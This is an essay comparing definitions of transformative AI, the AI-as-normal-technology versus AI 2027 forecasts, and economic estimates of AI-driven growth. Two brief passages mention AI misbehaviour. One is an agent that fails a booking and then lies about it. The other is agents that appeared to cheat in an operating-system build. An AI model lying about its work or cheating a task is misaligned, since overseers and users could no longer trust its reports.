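The phrase "transformative AI" became common after Holden Karnofsky used it in a 2016 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted a term that depended on AI's effects, so that nobody would have to decide whether a system was truly intelligent. He also listed more concrete conditions, each of which would be enough, such as AI that could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without help and at about the cost of hiring people.

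Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought people were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes, so their paper *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed three levels. *Narrowly transformative* AI could lead to practically irreversible change in one field, such as warfare or education. *Transformative* AI could do the same across most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. *Radically transformative* AI could cause change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so this is the level that corresponds to Karnofsky's transformative AI. Someone who says "AI will be transformative" may therefore be comparing it with electricity or with the invention of farming.

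Economists have preferred to define transformative AI with a number. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define it as AI that enables a sustained increase in total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is about 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. Electricity doesn't meet it, since by Robert Gordon's estimates American total factor productivity grew by a little under 2% a year between 1920 and 1970, when electricity and the combustion engine had most of their effect.

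Researchers at Open Philanthropy set a higher bar. In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra required a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, to 20% or 30% a year, assuming that people used the AI wherever it was profitable. Tom Davidson used 30% as the threshold for explosive growth in a 2021 report. Growth that fast would break with all past experience, but 30% is a round number, and economic theory gives no reason to treat 29% as different in kind.

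*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead defines transformative AI by ability, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. "If implemented", such AI would fully automate human labour. The paper contrasts this with normal technology, on the grounds that fully capable machines would replace human thinking instead of complementing it.

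Because the definition says "if implemented", a company could build AI that meets it in 2030 while laws, costs and habits keep most people in their jobs until 2050. Between those dates, two observers could disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived simply because one was judging what machines could do and the other what had happened to society. Cotra's definition is similar, since it assumes that businesses use AI wherever it pays.

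### "As large as the Industrial Revolution"

Several of these definitions refer to the Industrial Revolution, which is a less stable benchmark than it seems. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that the British economy grew by just under 2% a year between 1801 and 1831. Because the population was rising quickly, output per person grew by only about 0.5% a year, which would be considered weak today.

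Yet the change was eventually immense, because growth continued and mostly sped up. Output per person in Britain is now more than ten times what it was in the mid-18th century. The change was also large compared with what came before, since output per person had hardly grown for most of history.

"As large as the Industrial Revolution" could therefore refer to at least three things:

- *The pace.* If AI added 0.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per person, it would match early industrial Britain. That is not an exotic forecast. The OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 0.9 extra points of labour productivity growth covers it, and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is three times as fast.
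- *The total change.* If AI eventually made people ten times as rich, it would be comparable however long it took. At 2% a year, a tenfold rise takes 116 years.
- *The acceleration.* Cotra reasons that world growth rose about tenfold over the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration from today's 2% or 3% gives the figure of 20% to 30%.

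Three people could all say that AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution while having in mind growth rates that differ by a factor of 50 or more. The claim needs a timescale to be a forecast. *AI 2027* gives one by saying that the effect over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. If this refers to the total change in output per person, a tenfold rise in ten years requires growth of about 26% a year, which falls within Cotra's range. The rate is this high because the change happens within a decade, though Kokotajlo and colleagues may care more about who holds power than about output.

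Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. They write that when the first Industrial Revolution began, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They see their essay as a similar exercise. Someone who firmly holds their view could therefore accept that AI's total effect over a century will match that of the Industrial Revolution, but deny that this will happen by 2035.

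| Definition of transformative AI | What it requires | Did electricity meet the standard? | Could a firm believer in normal technology expect AI to meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Arguable | Yes, over many decades |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "narrowly transformative" | Potential for irreversible change in one field | Yes | Yes |
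| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "transformative" | Potential for irreversible change across most of life | Yes | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "radically transformative" | Potential for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | No | Yes, over many decades |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | Productivity growth at three to five times its historical average | No | Hardly, if effects spread as slowly as before |
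| Cotra | World growth of 20% to 30% a year if people use AI wherever it pays | No | Not for the foreseeable future |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | Machines able to do every economically valuable task better than people | No | Not while some essential work is too hard to specify |

The answers in the last column follow from the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, though they could add qualifications. For example, they might concede that 20% growth would be possible if every obstacle to using AI vanished, but add that their argument depends on those obstacles. Even so, a firm believer in normal technology can accept four of the seven definitions, so asking people whether they believe in transformative AI is a poor way to learn their view.

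### What policy depends on the labels

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from their view that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and build *resilience*, the capacity to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. They oppose drastic measures based on the assumption that people won't be able to control superintelligent AI, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI is normal technology. But if AI is going to escape human control, a country that has prepared only to cope with harm afterwards may not get the chance to do so.

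The label "normal technology" is a poor guide to the policies its proponents support. Narayanan thinks regulators should pay attention to AI development that runs in a closed loop without people, which he considers a more important and more practical target than thresholds for computing power. A legislator who heard only the label might conclude that existing law is enough.

The word "transformative" can mislead lawmakers just as badly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares proposals for sharing income when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. People's earnings from work may differ greatly between these situations. A law that promised every citizen an income once AI became "transformative" might take effect almost at once under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle definition, but never under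 one that requires full automation.

Labels can also affect how countries and companies behave. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence and said that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort people's understanding of the systems and direct public concern to the wrong places. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in an inevitable transformation creates pressure to get there first. A government that expects a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry even if its expectation is wrong.

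In November 2026 the education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education. Watters (2026) treats calling AI "normal" as at least a rhetorical move. To teachers deciding whether to have AI in their classrooms at all, the word can sound as though someone has already decided for them.

These arguments over labels are partly metalinguistic negotiations, like the two cooks' argument over whether to call the chili "spicy". This is especially clear for "normal", because Narayanan and Kapoor say that they chose the word to oppose treating AI as an exception, and that their thesis is partly a recommendation. Someone who agrees with all their forecasts could still reject the title because it might make governments complacent. Evidence about how legislators and voters understand "normal technology" could help settle that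 disagreement about the word's effects.

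## Whether the two positions contradict each other

In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They spent the workshop looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of points the two camps shared, and both camps rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result on 12 November 2025.

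The joint statement has eleven points, most of them about safety and policy. Three bear directly on how large AI's effect will be:

- Before "strong AGI", AI will be a normal technology.
- Strong AGI that companies develop and deploy in the near future would not be a normal technology.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

People use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in different senses, so the two teams explain in Asterisk that they mean something like "humans in the cloud". These would be AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

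Both camps can sincerely say that AI will be "at least as big as the internet" while expecting very different things, because the phrase only sets a minimum. The *AI 2027* team expects AI of that importance to be followed very quickly by AI that matters more than any previous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, although they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution.

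### Without the word "normal"

The two camps seem to disagree about whether AI is a normal technology. Chalmers's method of elimination is to ban that word and see whether they can still state a disagreement. Without "normal", the statement leaves three claims to consider:

- *Arrival:* someone will build strong AGI within about a decade.
- *Radical change:* if strong AGI arrives that soon, it will transform society.
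- *Gradual change:* until it arrives, AI will change society gradually.

Both camps accept the claims about radical and gradual change. They expect that, before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks, and that industries will hand work to AI slowly, as they come to trust it and rebuild their workflows around it. They disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. The *AI 2027* team thinks it will more likely than not come within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon.

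The method also requires that settling the new disagreement would settle the old one, and it would. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. If the *AI 2027* team became convinced that strong AGI was 50 years away, it would have little reason to deny that AI will be a normal technology for most of that time. So the dispute over "normal" is not merely verbal, and most of it is a disagreement over a forecast about strong AGI.

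The two sides mostly agree about gradual change, but in a footnote the *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if years pass between AI matching top humans at many jobs and matching them at nearly all. This difference is small compared with their disagreement about the arrival of strong AGI.

### "Developed and deployed"

This result depends on both camps meaning the same thing by "strong AGI", and they may not. The camps share a definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor add in Asterisk that any notion of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment". On this view, nobody can tell whether a system is AGI by examining it alone, because what it can do also depends on the data, tools and institutions around it.

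Suppose that in 2031 a company has a system that beats top accountants, lawyers and engineers in every test it can devise, but nobody outside the company has used the system yet. A member of the *AI 2027* team could say that the company has developed strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that this won't be known until the system has done those jobs in real firms, with real clients and incomplete records. The two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether strong AGI exists, and that part of their disagreement would be verbal.

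Another part of the disagreement would be substantive. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company could build such a system in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think it would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. This is a claim about how AI systems acquire abilities, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

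Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects mainly because deploying AI throughout an economy takes decades. So when they agree that strong AGI would bring radical change if companies developed *and deployed* it within a decade, they are imagining a case in which most of the obstacles they describe have already been overcome. Two doctors might similarly agree that a drug will wipe out a disease if every patient takes it, while disagreeing about whether most patients will ever be able to get it.

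The camps' agreement about radical change disappears, or at least shrinks a great deal, if a company has developed such a system but not yet deployed it widely. *AI 2027* predicts that the company would use the system first for AI research, which needs no permission from hospitals or courts, and that capabilities would rise steeply as a result. Narayanan said in the July 2026 keynote that no milestone a company might reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

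### Without "strong AGI" as well

If "strong AGI" is causing trouble, it can go too, along with "AGI" and "superintelligence". Several disagreements remain:

| Claim | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| By the mid-2030s, a company will have AI that does virtually everything top humans do, faster and more cheaply | More likely than not | No |
| In 2075, there will still be many jobs that people do better than the best AI | No, if the team's dates are roughly right | Yes |
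| Once AIs do all the work of AI research, their abilities will improve very quickly | Yes | No, because of limits such as a lack of real-world data |
| Within ten years, AI will stop failing spectacularly at simple errands | Probably | No, it will probably take much longer |

The 2075 in the table comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in the joint statement that humans will outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Before that, the AI Futures Project had complained, in a reply that Scott Alexander helped write, that it couldn't get them to commit to a timeline. It could only guess at 50 to 100 years, because Narayanan and Kapoor had compared their exercise to predicting electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. The new claim doesn't give a probability for each decade, but it is definite enough to contradict the other camp's dates.

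Those dates have moved several times. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about a year and a half. Progress in coding had been faster than the two men expected. For instance, Kokotajlo now thought the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, instead of every 5.5.

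In its next update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research during 2027, he said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). These revisions are all small compared with the gap between the camps. Even Lifland's median of 2035, the most distant the team gave, is 40 years before the end of the period covered by Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about jobs.

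The same update also clarifies what the team is forecasting, which matters more than the new dates. The team had not made clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually happen or when they would happen if technical difficulty were the only obstacle, and some members had been assuming the second without saying so. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible", for example with no government intervention to slow it down.

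Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting for a world with governments, regulators and cautious customers. They could accept that AI would reach some level by 2030 if everyone raced towards it, and still expect it later because not everyone will. The two camps' dates may therefore differ partly because the camps are answering different questions. This can't explain most of the gap, since Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the technical forecast, but a fair comparison of the dates first requires knowing what they would expect if nobody tried to slow AI down.

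The disagreement is much easier to measure when both sides give probabilities for the same event. In the conversation with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would start improving itself fast enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months without extra computing power. Kokotajlo put the chance at over 50%. Patel, the host, had expected a debate but found that the two men agreed on much more than he expected. They thought the difference in probability was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to justify a serious plan. Erdil does not speak for the normal-technology view, but his disagreement with Kokotajlo about this event does not depend on what either man means by "normal".

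### "Many jobs"

The claim about jobs is the clearest contradiction in the table, but its wording is also loose. "Virtually everything" leaves room for a few exceptions, and an economy with thousands of occupations could contain "many" exceptions that employ hardly anyone. And some people may always prefer a human priest or bartender, however good the alternative.

The camps could deal with this by asking how many of 100 common jobs people will still do better than the best AI in 2045, judging only the quality of the work. If the *AI 2027* team's median forecasts are roughly right, the answer is close to zero. For their 50-year claim to mean much, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give a much larger number.

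Lifland and Kapoor had already found a more specific version of this disagreement in a public debate in May 2025. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the debate, Kapoor expected AI to redefine many jobs and thought people would play an important part in monitoring AI systems and checking their work. Lifland thought this would last only for a brief transition, until AIs became better than people at checking other AIs. Neither position depends on how one defines "job" or "AGI". One could test them by planting errors in AI-written work and comparing the number caught by trained people with the number caught by AI systems.

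The debate also helps explain how Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks while people remain better at many jobs. If a lawyer stops drafting contracts and starts checking the drafts of fifty AI agents, AI has taken over most of the old tasks, but the lawyer still has work. A disagreement about whether to call this "the same job" would be verbal, unlike one about whether the lawyer's checking improves the contracts.

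### Predictions the camps shared

The joint statement also contains forecasts that both camps agreed on, and some of these can already be compared with events. Both expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look "basically like it does today", that people would still do most of the work, and that AIs would not be able to discover new science independently.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the famous computer science problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Many researchers had assumed that the number of steps any method needs would grow exponentially with *n*, but for the new algorithm it grows more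 slowly.

A signatory defending the prediction could say that this is mathematics, not science. If the word "science" is banned, both sides can agree that an AI found something important that no human had known, and that it did so without running an experiment. If the signatory accepts all of that and objects only to the word, the objection is verbal. It would be substantive if it came with a forecast, for example that no AI will make a comparable discovery in medicine by 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to make that forecast, since they argue that new knowledge in such fields requires experiments on people, which society will not and should not let AI developers scale up quickly.

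One could object instead to the word "independently". Some questions about independence are factual, and *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., May 2026) raises several. Google had said that its agents built an operating system from a single prompt, without human guidance or corrections during the final run. But the prompt was thousands of lines long, the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and Google did not make clear whether anyone had restarted, approved or fixed anything by hand.

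The same questions apply to the 3-SAT result: whether a person chose the problem, how many attempts failed, and who turned the core idea into a complete proof. The answers could show that people contributed more, or less, than "no human input" suggests. But if everyone knew the answers and still argued about whether the discovery was independent, they would be arguing about what "independent" means. Doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor, and few people deny that their discoveries are their own.

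The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, is weaker evidence against the prediction because it had a human co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits it to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Without the 3-SAT result, a signatory could reasonably say that AI still needed a human partner for such discoveries. Given that result, the shared prediction looks wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science, more than two years before its target date. It remains open for the experimental sciences.

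Later evidence has weakened another shared claim. The two camps wrote that AI before strong AGI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Six months later, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues saw mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. So two of the signatories, Kapoor and Narayanan, had come to accept something the statement seemed to rule out. The camps could answer that the limit to "certain kinds of tasks" is important, but their original sentence didn't include it.

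The expectation about work has held up better. In a May 2026 essay on the same site, Kapoor noted Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

### Benchmarks and a flight to Paris

Both camps also expected AI to "saturate" most existing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. They meant that a single system would match or beat expert humans on every task in a benchmark, without special tuning for each one. By December 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the prediction is on course. It was not very risky, though. The heading in Asterisk is that most benchmarks "will likely" saturate soon, but the more specific version below it is only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028, which almost nothing could prove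 wrong.

Nor does saturation help to decide between the camps. Evidence changes the odds between two views only if one of them made it more likely than the other did:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on view A ÷ probability of the evidence on view B)

If both camps gave saturation a 90% chance, dividing one probability by the other would give 1, so saturation wouldn't change the odds of either camp being right. The camps disagree about how much a high score means. SWE-Bench, for example, tests whether AI can fix reported problems in real software. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks like this have poor *construct validity*, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure, so a superhuman score wouldn't show that AI can replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team agrees that scores and usefulness differ, but thinks the gap is smaller.

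The formula also shows why the 3-SAT result could matter even though neither camp expected anything like it. If, for illustration, the *AI 2027* team would have given it a 20% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor 5%, the result should multiply the odds in favour of the team's view by four. The team's surprise was probably smaller, because it agreed only "barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. But the result is evidence about how quickly AI gains abilities, and has much less bearing on how quickly hospitals and law firms change.

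The forecast about booking a flight is the hardest to check. None of the signatories would be "that surprised" if, at the end of 2029, AI systems couldn't reliably handle a request like "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. An agent that books flights well in 2026 doesn't contradict this, because the signatories may not be surprised by success either.

The word "reliably" also needs a specified failure rate. The signatories compare AI with a human travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient flight but wouldn't send a customer to London by accident. They worry that an AI might occasionally get distracted, fail to book anything and then lie about it. Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If an agent makes *n* bookings without a serious mistake, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. A hundred such bookings show only that the rate is probably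 below 3%, and showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Two people who watched the same hundred bookings could therefore disagree about whether the agent was reliable only because one wanted a failure rate below 5% and the other below 0.1%.

The two camps also no longer share a forecast for strong AGI. In November 2025, all the signatories thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Patel reported that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. The workshop participants found no strong disagreement about the near future in 2025, but the two camps would find at least one if they repeated the exercise now.

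### The objection that the camps have different worldviews

In *On different worldviews*, a blogger who leans towards the normal-technology camp argues that comparing the camps claim by claim misses the point, because they differ less in their concrete predictions than in how they look at the world. One camp focuses on AI and what it might do, while the other focuses on society and treats AI as one of many things that affect it. The blogger compares this to politics, where the left is most concerned with injustice against the oppressed and the right with threats to social order.

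Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. If that is right, elimination may fail, because people with rival worldviews might not share enough vocabulary to restate their dispute. Their main example is their exchange with Alexander, so it is a good test of how far elimination can go.

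The two sides sometimes talk past each other about self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's role in AI research would probably increase gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". The AI Futures Project replied that it agreed. Its own forecasts contain no sudden jumps, only curves that become very steep, and it argued that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

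So the argument over "gradual" and "discontinuous" was verbal, but the two sides still disagree about how fast progress would be. If AIs did all the work of AI research, how many years' worth of progress at the present rate would they make in one year? Narayanan and Kapoor would give a much lower number than Kokotajlo.

They would also say that this number isn't very important, because most of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI. The AI Futures Project answers that a sufficiently capable AI could help remove such limits, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. So the two sides can also disagree about how much very capable AI could shorten the time it takes to get a drug approved or a factory built. Both sides understand that question and can answer it without the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

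Learning from experience is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI took more than two decades to learn to drive because developers couldn't safely let it practise on the roads as freely as a chess program practises against itself. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the real problem is that AI needs far more examples than people do, which could change. A reader of the joint statement usefully asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they think it extremely unlikely that AI will learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000.

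### What "human ability" means

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion caused more confusion. The AI Futures Project objected that it saw no reason to place the limit of what is possible at the human level, although it granted that there may not be much room to improve in forecasting. It argued that evolution didn't select people for accurate forecasting, and that in most fields someone exceptional eventually beats the previous best, often with better tools, so the current record doesn't show the limit of what is possible.

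Narayanan and Kapoor found this baffling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they ask whether Alexander thinks they are suggesting that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. By human ability they mean what people can do with their training, knowledge and tools, including AI. They also don't think the limit on forecasting is fixed, since better polling, for example, makes better forecasts possible. Alexander objected that human performance keeps improving, which they consider a central part of their own view.

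Chalmers's method of numbering a word's senses separates two kinds of ability. *Ability-1* is what people can do with their brains alone, and *ability-2* is what they can do with training and tools. Both sides agree that ability-1 is limited and that AI could surpass it at many things. They also agree that ability-2 has risen and will keep rising. Much of the argument about evolution was therefore irrelevant to their disagreement.

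But ability-2 needs a further restriction. If the tools include the best available AI, a team of people can copy its forecasts, and the team will never do worse than the AI as long as it knows when not to change them. The claim that AI can't outperform people would then be almost trivially true. Narayanan and Kapoor's original prediction avoids this by allowing only "simple automated tools", and in that form it could be false. Alexander addressed that version, arguing that someone writing in 1980 would have placed the limit at professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and that both would have been wrong.

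A better way to find out what people contribute would be to compare the AI's forecasts with those of a team that uses the same AI and is free to change its answers. People are adding something if the team does better, and nothing if it doesn't, however one defines human ability. The two sides could each predict the result for 2030.

"Intelligence" needs the same treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too poorly defined to measure on a single scale, and prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. The AI Futures Project cites a partly satirical paper that uses arguments of this kind to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A long, thin snake may or may not count as larger than a person, depending on whether one goes by length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger by any reasonable measure. This is a good defence of using vague words for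 extreme cases, but the AI Futures Project doesn't need the word "intelligence". It can ask whether an AI system could take control of a country against its government's wishes, which is a question about power on which the camps disagree.

### Where the camps disagree about the present

The camps even describe current AI use differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures could be true, because a doctor can consult ChatGPT about a drug dose without asking it about a diagnosis. The figures would conflict only if they came from asking the same doctors the same question.

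The two sides also have different users in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor study places where mistakes can do serious harm, such as hospitals and courts, and explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI changes society, and focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI can spread slowly in hospitals while spreading quickly in AI companies, so naming the institutions each side is talking about would resolve some of the disagreement. They would still disagree about which institutions matter most for everyone else, which depends largely on whether AI companies can use AI to make their own systems much more powerful.

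Elimination therefore works on most of the exchange, although it takes patience and sometimes several rounds. It works less well when one side declines to answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor often have when asked about 2035 or 2045. Their 50-year claim about jobs suggests that they don't always refuse.

The camps' behaviour is also evidence against the strong version of the worldview objection. People from both camps wrote eleven points together, which they could hardly have done without a common vocabulary, and they were planning to develop measurements that would show which future was approaching. Narayanan and Kapoor say that written rebuttals go badly but moderated conversations have gone well, because each side can stop and ask what the other means. We would expect this if the trouble came from ordinary misunderstandings, which people can clear up.

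The two AI camps still differ in outlook. The AI Futures Project compares their dispute to one that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020, when nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. "Growthers" extended the curve of rising cases and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes quickly and distrusted simple extrapolation, even if they couldn't say exactly what would stop the virus. Alexander and colleagues use the example to argue for preparing early. It also shows that people who reason very differently can still make predictions about the same thing. Both groups had expectations about the number of cases, and within weeks the count showed which group had been closer. The two AI camps may have to wait much longer, since Lifland's median in the joint statement was 2035 and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about jobs runs to 2075.

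## Why estimates of AI's effect on growth differ

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth often start from the same equation, which makes their disagreements easier to pin down than a debate over words like "normal" and "big". If two economists accept the equation but get different results, they must have put in different numbers, such as how many tasks AI can do or how much it saves on each. Those numbers are claims about the world, so agreeing on definitions won't settle the disagreement.

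### One formula, several answers

Acemoglu's low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* relies on Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, when one part of the economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises in proportion to that part's share of the economy. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the version for AI as a product of four numbers:

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where AI is worth its cost × labour's share of costs × saving in labour costs per task

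According to Cunningham, Acemoglu's 2024 draft assumes that AI can do 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It also assumes that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Since labour makes up about 57% of production costs, the estimated gain is 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because early studies of AI at work looked at tasks that are easy for it to learn. AI Frontiers explains that such tasks, like transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success, which harder tasks like diagnosing a cough often lack. Allowing for harder tasks lowers Acemoglu's estimate to 0.53%.

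Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula. *Ignore the doomsayers*, by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, gives the result as between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median compounds to about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's total.

Getting from Acemoglu's 0.71% to 7% requires more optimistic values for at least two inputs. If firms found it profitable to automate every task AI can do, instead of 23% of them, the gain would rise only to 3.1%. If AI could do every task in the economy but only 23% were profitable to automate, it would rise to 3.5%. Suppose instead that AI can do 50% of tasks, 60% of those are worth automating, and it saves 40% of the labour cost on each. With Acemoglu's labour share, the gain is 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year. Each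 of these three inputs is only one and a half to three times Acemoglu's, but together they multiply his result by almost ten.

Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range, so they consider it possible. Their second method compares AI with earlier technologies instead of using the formula. They expect AI to add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth if it matches the effect of digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 points if it matches that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

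### Which inputs have moved

Estimates of how much work AI can do have risen. Acemoglu's estimate of 20% of tasks comes from a 2023 study, before AI agents could take on whole software jobs. In 2025, Penn Wharton's economists classed 42% of jobs as exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their tasks. The two measures differ slightly because one counts tasks and the other counts jobs. Penn Wharton kept Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed work is worth automating. It expects AI to affect about 10% of GDP, roughly twice Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, largely because its estimate of exposure is higher.

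The 23% figure looks out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images, and it depends on what AI costs. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 94% a year, which suggests that many more tasks are now worth automating. But firms also have to pay to reorganize their work and check the results, and AI's effect on growth depends heavily on how quickly they do this. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* describes OECD estimates that adapt Acemoglu's framework and assume slow, medium or fast adoption. For the United States and other highly exposed countries, the estimates range from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

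The assumed saving per task has varied least between estimates. The OECD's economists assume 30%, and Penn Wharton assumes 25% now, rising to 40% over the coming decades.

The estimates also depend on the time period, which the formula doesn't show. The IMF's yearly estimate is higher than Acemoglu's partly because its economists apply nearly the same inputs over five years instead of ten.

Most newer estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. *AI Economics* compares his calculation with Anthropic's from January 2026, which used the same framework and produced an estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) expect AI to add up to 0.9 points a year to American TFP growth, while the top of their 2024 range for the OECD was 0.6. The evidence now supports Aghion and Bunel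 more than it did, but all these figures are still forecasts, and all are far below the 18% or 30% growth in the large scenarios.

### How bottlenecks limit growth

Hulten's theorem is most accurate for small improvements. When AI makes some tasks far cheaper, those tasks become a small part of total costs, and the economy's output depends increasingly on the tasks AI hasn't improved.

Suppose the lawyers at a firm spend half their time on research and half in court, and every case needs both. If AI makes the research instant, they can spend all their time in court and take twice as many cases, but no more than that. In general, output is the weighted harmonic mean of the productivities of the tasks:

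output = 1 / (*w*₁/*x*₁ + *w*₂/*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ/*x*ₙ)

Each *w* is the share of working time that a task takes up today, and each *x* is people's productivity at that task as a multiple of today's. Today every *x* is 1 and output is 1. If AI makes half of the work ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8. Unlimited productivity in that half raises output only to 2.

If AI made productivity unlimited in 90% of the work, output would rise tenfold, and at 99% it would rise a hundredfold. So the predictions that AI will do "90% of the work" and "nearly all of it" may sound similar, but the output they imply could differ by a factor of ten.

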